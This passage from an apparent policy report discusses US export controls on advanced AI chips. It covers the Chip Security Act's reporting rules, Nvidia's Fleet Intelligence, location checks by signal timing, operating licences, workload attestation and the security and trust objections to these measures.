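| Issue a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
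| Require stronger mechanisms after the assessment | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within two years | December 2030 |

Under the reporting rule, companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report evidence of tampering. An owner couldn't avoid attention just by disconnecting a chip, because BIS would learn that the check had failed.

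The committee's version also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, but does not require it to. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that the record should be mandatory. IAPS also considers location checks more effective with a central registry. Without a registry, BIS might learn that a chip is missing but not know who last owned it.

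Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could prepare for them. Advance notice would help an owner hide a forbidden customer's records. It would help less if the owner had sent 10,000 chips to China, because the owner would have to bring them back or build convincing replicas with the right serial numbers.

The bill is close to becoming law. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval the bill needed to go into the final package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators made few changes to the bill but had not yet released the final text. Congress still has to pass the package, which it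 has done every year for half a century.

Eastland says the final version will require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If inventory monitoring is enough on its own, Fleet Intelligence might already satisfy the requirement, however reliable its location checks are.

### Whether the industry can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, wrote that the bill's requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist, says that Nvidia was more confident in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he raised the requirements in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives replied that of course they could do it.

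Foster also said Nvidia never put this in writing, and Infobae notes that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. He has an interest in making the bill look practical, so his recollection alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, since it would make little sense to require a tool that didn't work.

Other specialists think basic checks are possible now. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the methods as mature. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* sets out several that governments could introduce in about a year, which matches the bill's first deadline.

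The industry's objection is more convincing on scale and security. Fleet Intelligence covers a small fraction of the world's chips, and most users so far have adopted it to manage their own machines. No public test has shown how well signal timing works on millions of chips when some owners are trying to defeat it.

### Location and use

The case for controls built into AI chips seems stronger when the chips are owned outside the major cloud companies, because such controls don't need a cloud company's cooperation. Aarne, Fist and Withers made the general case for these controls in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security. They proposed secure features that would let governments adjust a chip's permitted uses after its sale, as an alternative to broad export bans.

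Location checks can show where chips are, but not who controls or uses them. If 100,000 of Megaspeed's chips had all answered a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, officials would have known that the chips were within 500 kilometres of it and had not gone to China. Malaysia's trade ministry is still trying to establish this for some of the company's chips. But officials would not have learned who controlled Megaspeed or whether a Chinese company was using the chips over the internet.

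Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives a similar example. A chip in Singapore would pass the same location check whether it was running services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

Rentals of this kind are common. Zakaria told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies could use almost a million H100-equivalents in South-East Asian data centres. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes cloud access as the easiest way around chip controls. Better location checks could increase demand for cloud access by making smuggling harder.

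Location checks would also add little to oversight of large owners that operate openly. Anyone with satellite images can find SpaceXAI's data centres in Memphis, and the Chip Security Act doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. BIS knows where G42 and Humain plan to put their chips. Confirming that the chips had stayed there would help, but BIS would still need other evidence of how they were being used.

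However, a registry that recorded locations could help governments find hidden clusters. If ten companies each bought 6,000 H100s and the registry later showed all 60,000 in the same area, a regulator would have reason to ask whether they formed one frontier-capable cluster. Rules that treat each company separately might not require any of them to report this.

The case for location checks therefore depends more on smuggling than on outside ownership. BIS can use the checks to learn whether a chip has left the place where its owner may use it, but not whether the owner is misusing it there.

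### Operating licences and workload attestation

Foster originally wanted to control whether chips could run as well as where they were. In 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that he planned to direct regulators to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act leaves this out, so BIS could learn that a chip was in China but could not switch it off. According to Infobae, Foster will propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting.

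An operating licence could be a digital message that names a particular chip, with an expiry date. A regulator, or a company acting for it, would sign the message so that the owner couldn't alter it. A secure part of the chip would check the signature and date whenever the chip started and at intervals afterwards. Without a valid licence, the chip would run slowly or not at all.

Such a licence would address the main weakness in the Gulf agreements, which is that the United States can withhold new chips but can't stop those already delivered. If G42's chips needed a new licence every 30 days, BIS could stop them within a month by refusing to renew the licence. During a 90-day training run, it would have two chances to do this.

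BIS would still have to decide whether to renew the licence. It could refuse because the chip was in the wrong country, but it would need information about who was using the chip, or what for, to refuse because of a forbidden customer or an unsafe training run. An operating licence would therefore strengthen enforcement but not replace customer checks.

Workload attestation could supply some of the missing information. A chip or a nearby device would produce a signed record of the computation. A developer could use this record to prove, for example, that a training run stayed below 10^26 operations, in principle without revealing its data or model. The attestation in Fleet Intelligence covers only the chip's identity, firmware and configuration.

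Neither design is ready to control frontier AI. Aarne, Fist and Withers argued in 2024 that commercial chips already had many of the security features that an operating licence would need. But those features would have to withstand owners who can open the machines and spend months attacking them. Tee and Happel's concern about stolen keys also applies, since anyone who extracted or replaced a chip's keys might be able to forge its licence.

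Workload attestation is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (2026), a paper from the University of Oxford, describes AI verification as a recently emerged field and cites three major works that set out its open problems. The paper deals with recording the data that enter and leave a cluster without trusting the cluster's processors, which would help if the owner might have tampered with the chips.

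Fleet Intelligence already collects cruder evidence, including power and network measurements like those Heim and colleagues would use to recognise a large training run. Nvidia presents the tool to BIS as a way to verify identity and location, but a regulator could ask for the other measurements too. Customers could reasonably object that these measurements would reveal more about their business than location checks do.

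| Measure | What a regulator could learn | Could it stop the chips? | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | Which chips an owner has, their condition and roughly where they are | No | Covers more than 100,000 GPUs |
| Signal timing | The greatest distance between a chip and a trusted server | No | Usable now, but not proven on millions of chips |
| Operating licence | Whether a chip has permission to run | Yes, unless the owner defeats the protection | Proposed |
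| Workload attestation | Selected facts about a computation | Not by itself | Research |
| Legal duties on operators | Customers and usage, as the operator records them | Yes, if the operator obeys | In force for some rentals |

### Old chips and other makers

Companies were already running millions of AI chips before Nvidia required anyone to report their locations. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a firmware update may be enough to add location checks based on signal timing to existing chips. But the chips' owners would have to install it, and owners with something to hide would have the least reason to.

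The Chip Security Act appears to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay with their current owners. Their share of the total will shrink as companies buy newer ones, but enough will remain for frontier training runs. Controls on new chips will therefore take years to cover most of the computing power that matters, even if they work perfectly.

Fleet Intelligence also covers only Nvidia's products. Google's TPUs accounted for nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Anthropic is leasing TPUs of its own. The Chip Security Act would apply to advanced American chips from any maker, but only once they went abroad, so it would not cover TPUs in Louisiana or Huawei chips in China.

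Trade groups say compulsory tracking would drive foreign buyers to Chinese chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. For now, buyers have few good alternatives to Nvidia's best chips for training. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server supplier with an office in Malaysia, says his company would gladly install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software if it helped customers get approval. Buyers might be less willing to accept chips that a foreign government could switch off.

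### Security and trust

Nvidia has long opposed anything that would let an outsider disable its chips. In August 2025 it said that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Hackers might find and use any hidden way of controlling a chip.

This objection has little force against signal timing, which only requires a chip to answer a message, but it is much stronger against operating licences. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences to smugglers, and a fault in the renewal system could shut down chips that hospitals and laboratories depend on. The issuer could also use the licences for political pressure, which would worry any state that bought chips to become less dependent on the United States.

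Some critics fear that once governments require location checks, they will add more intrusive controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that signal timing reveals only a chip's approximate region, not which models or data its owner is using, and that chip companies already collect more sensitive information. That is a fair answer on privacy, but Foster's planned licensing bill suggests that the critics are right to expect further proposals.

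Buyers may distrust even a harmless check. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that such functions could give the US government a backdoor, according to Shilov in *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors. Publishing the agent's source code should reassure some customers about what it collects, but European neoclouds will still have to send operating data to an American company.

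Location checks are also a problem for states that run isolated data centres, because a chip must be connected to the internet to answer a remote server. The UAE's head of cyber security already treats remote access by suppliers as a security risk. Such a state might accept physical inspections more easily, although CSET found that they catch fewer smuggled chips per dollar.

### Legal duties on operators

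Governments can get much of the information they want by placing duties on whoever runs the chips. The remote-access rule applies to both old and new chips and doesn't depend on any hardware feature. A regulator could also require large operators to log chip-hours and power use and to admit inspectors. These measures would cost money in staff and paperwork, but they could begin before chipmakers design anything new or owners replace their machines.

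The industry has become more willing to accept such duties. In July 2026 Nvidia warned that the Remote Access Security Act could have "a material impact" on its business, according to The Standard. By the end of November, Nvidia supported legislation to give the remote-access rule a firm legal basis. The defence package may provide part of that basis, because it also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

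Legal duties are weakest when an operator lies or a country won't enforce them. Location checks help with lies about where chips are. A neocloud in Johor, for example, couldn't easily claim to hold 10,000 chips that had gone to China. The checks also show whether chips remain in a country whose government has agreed to enforce the rules. BIS could test the checks now by making signal timing, along with customer records and inspections, a condition of its next licence for Humain.
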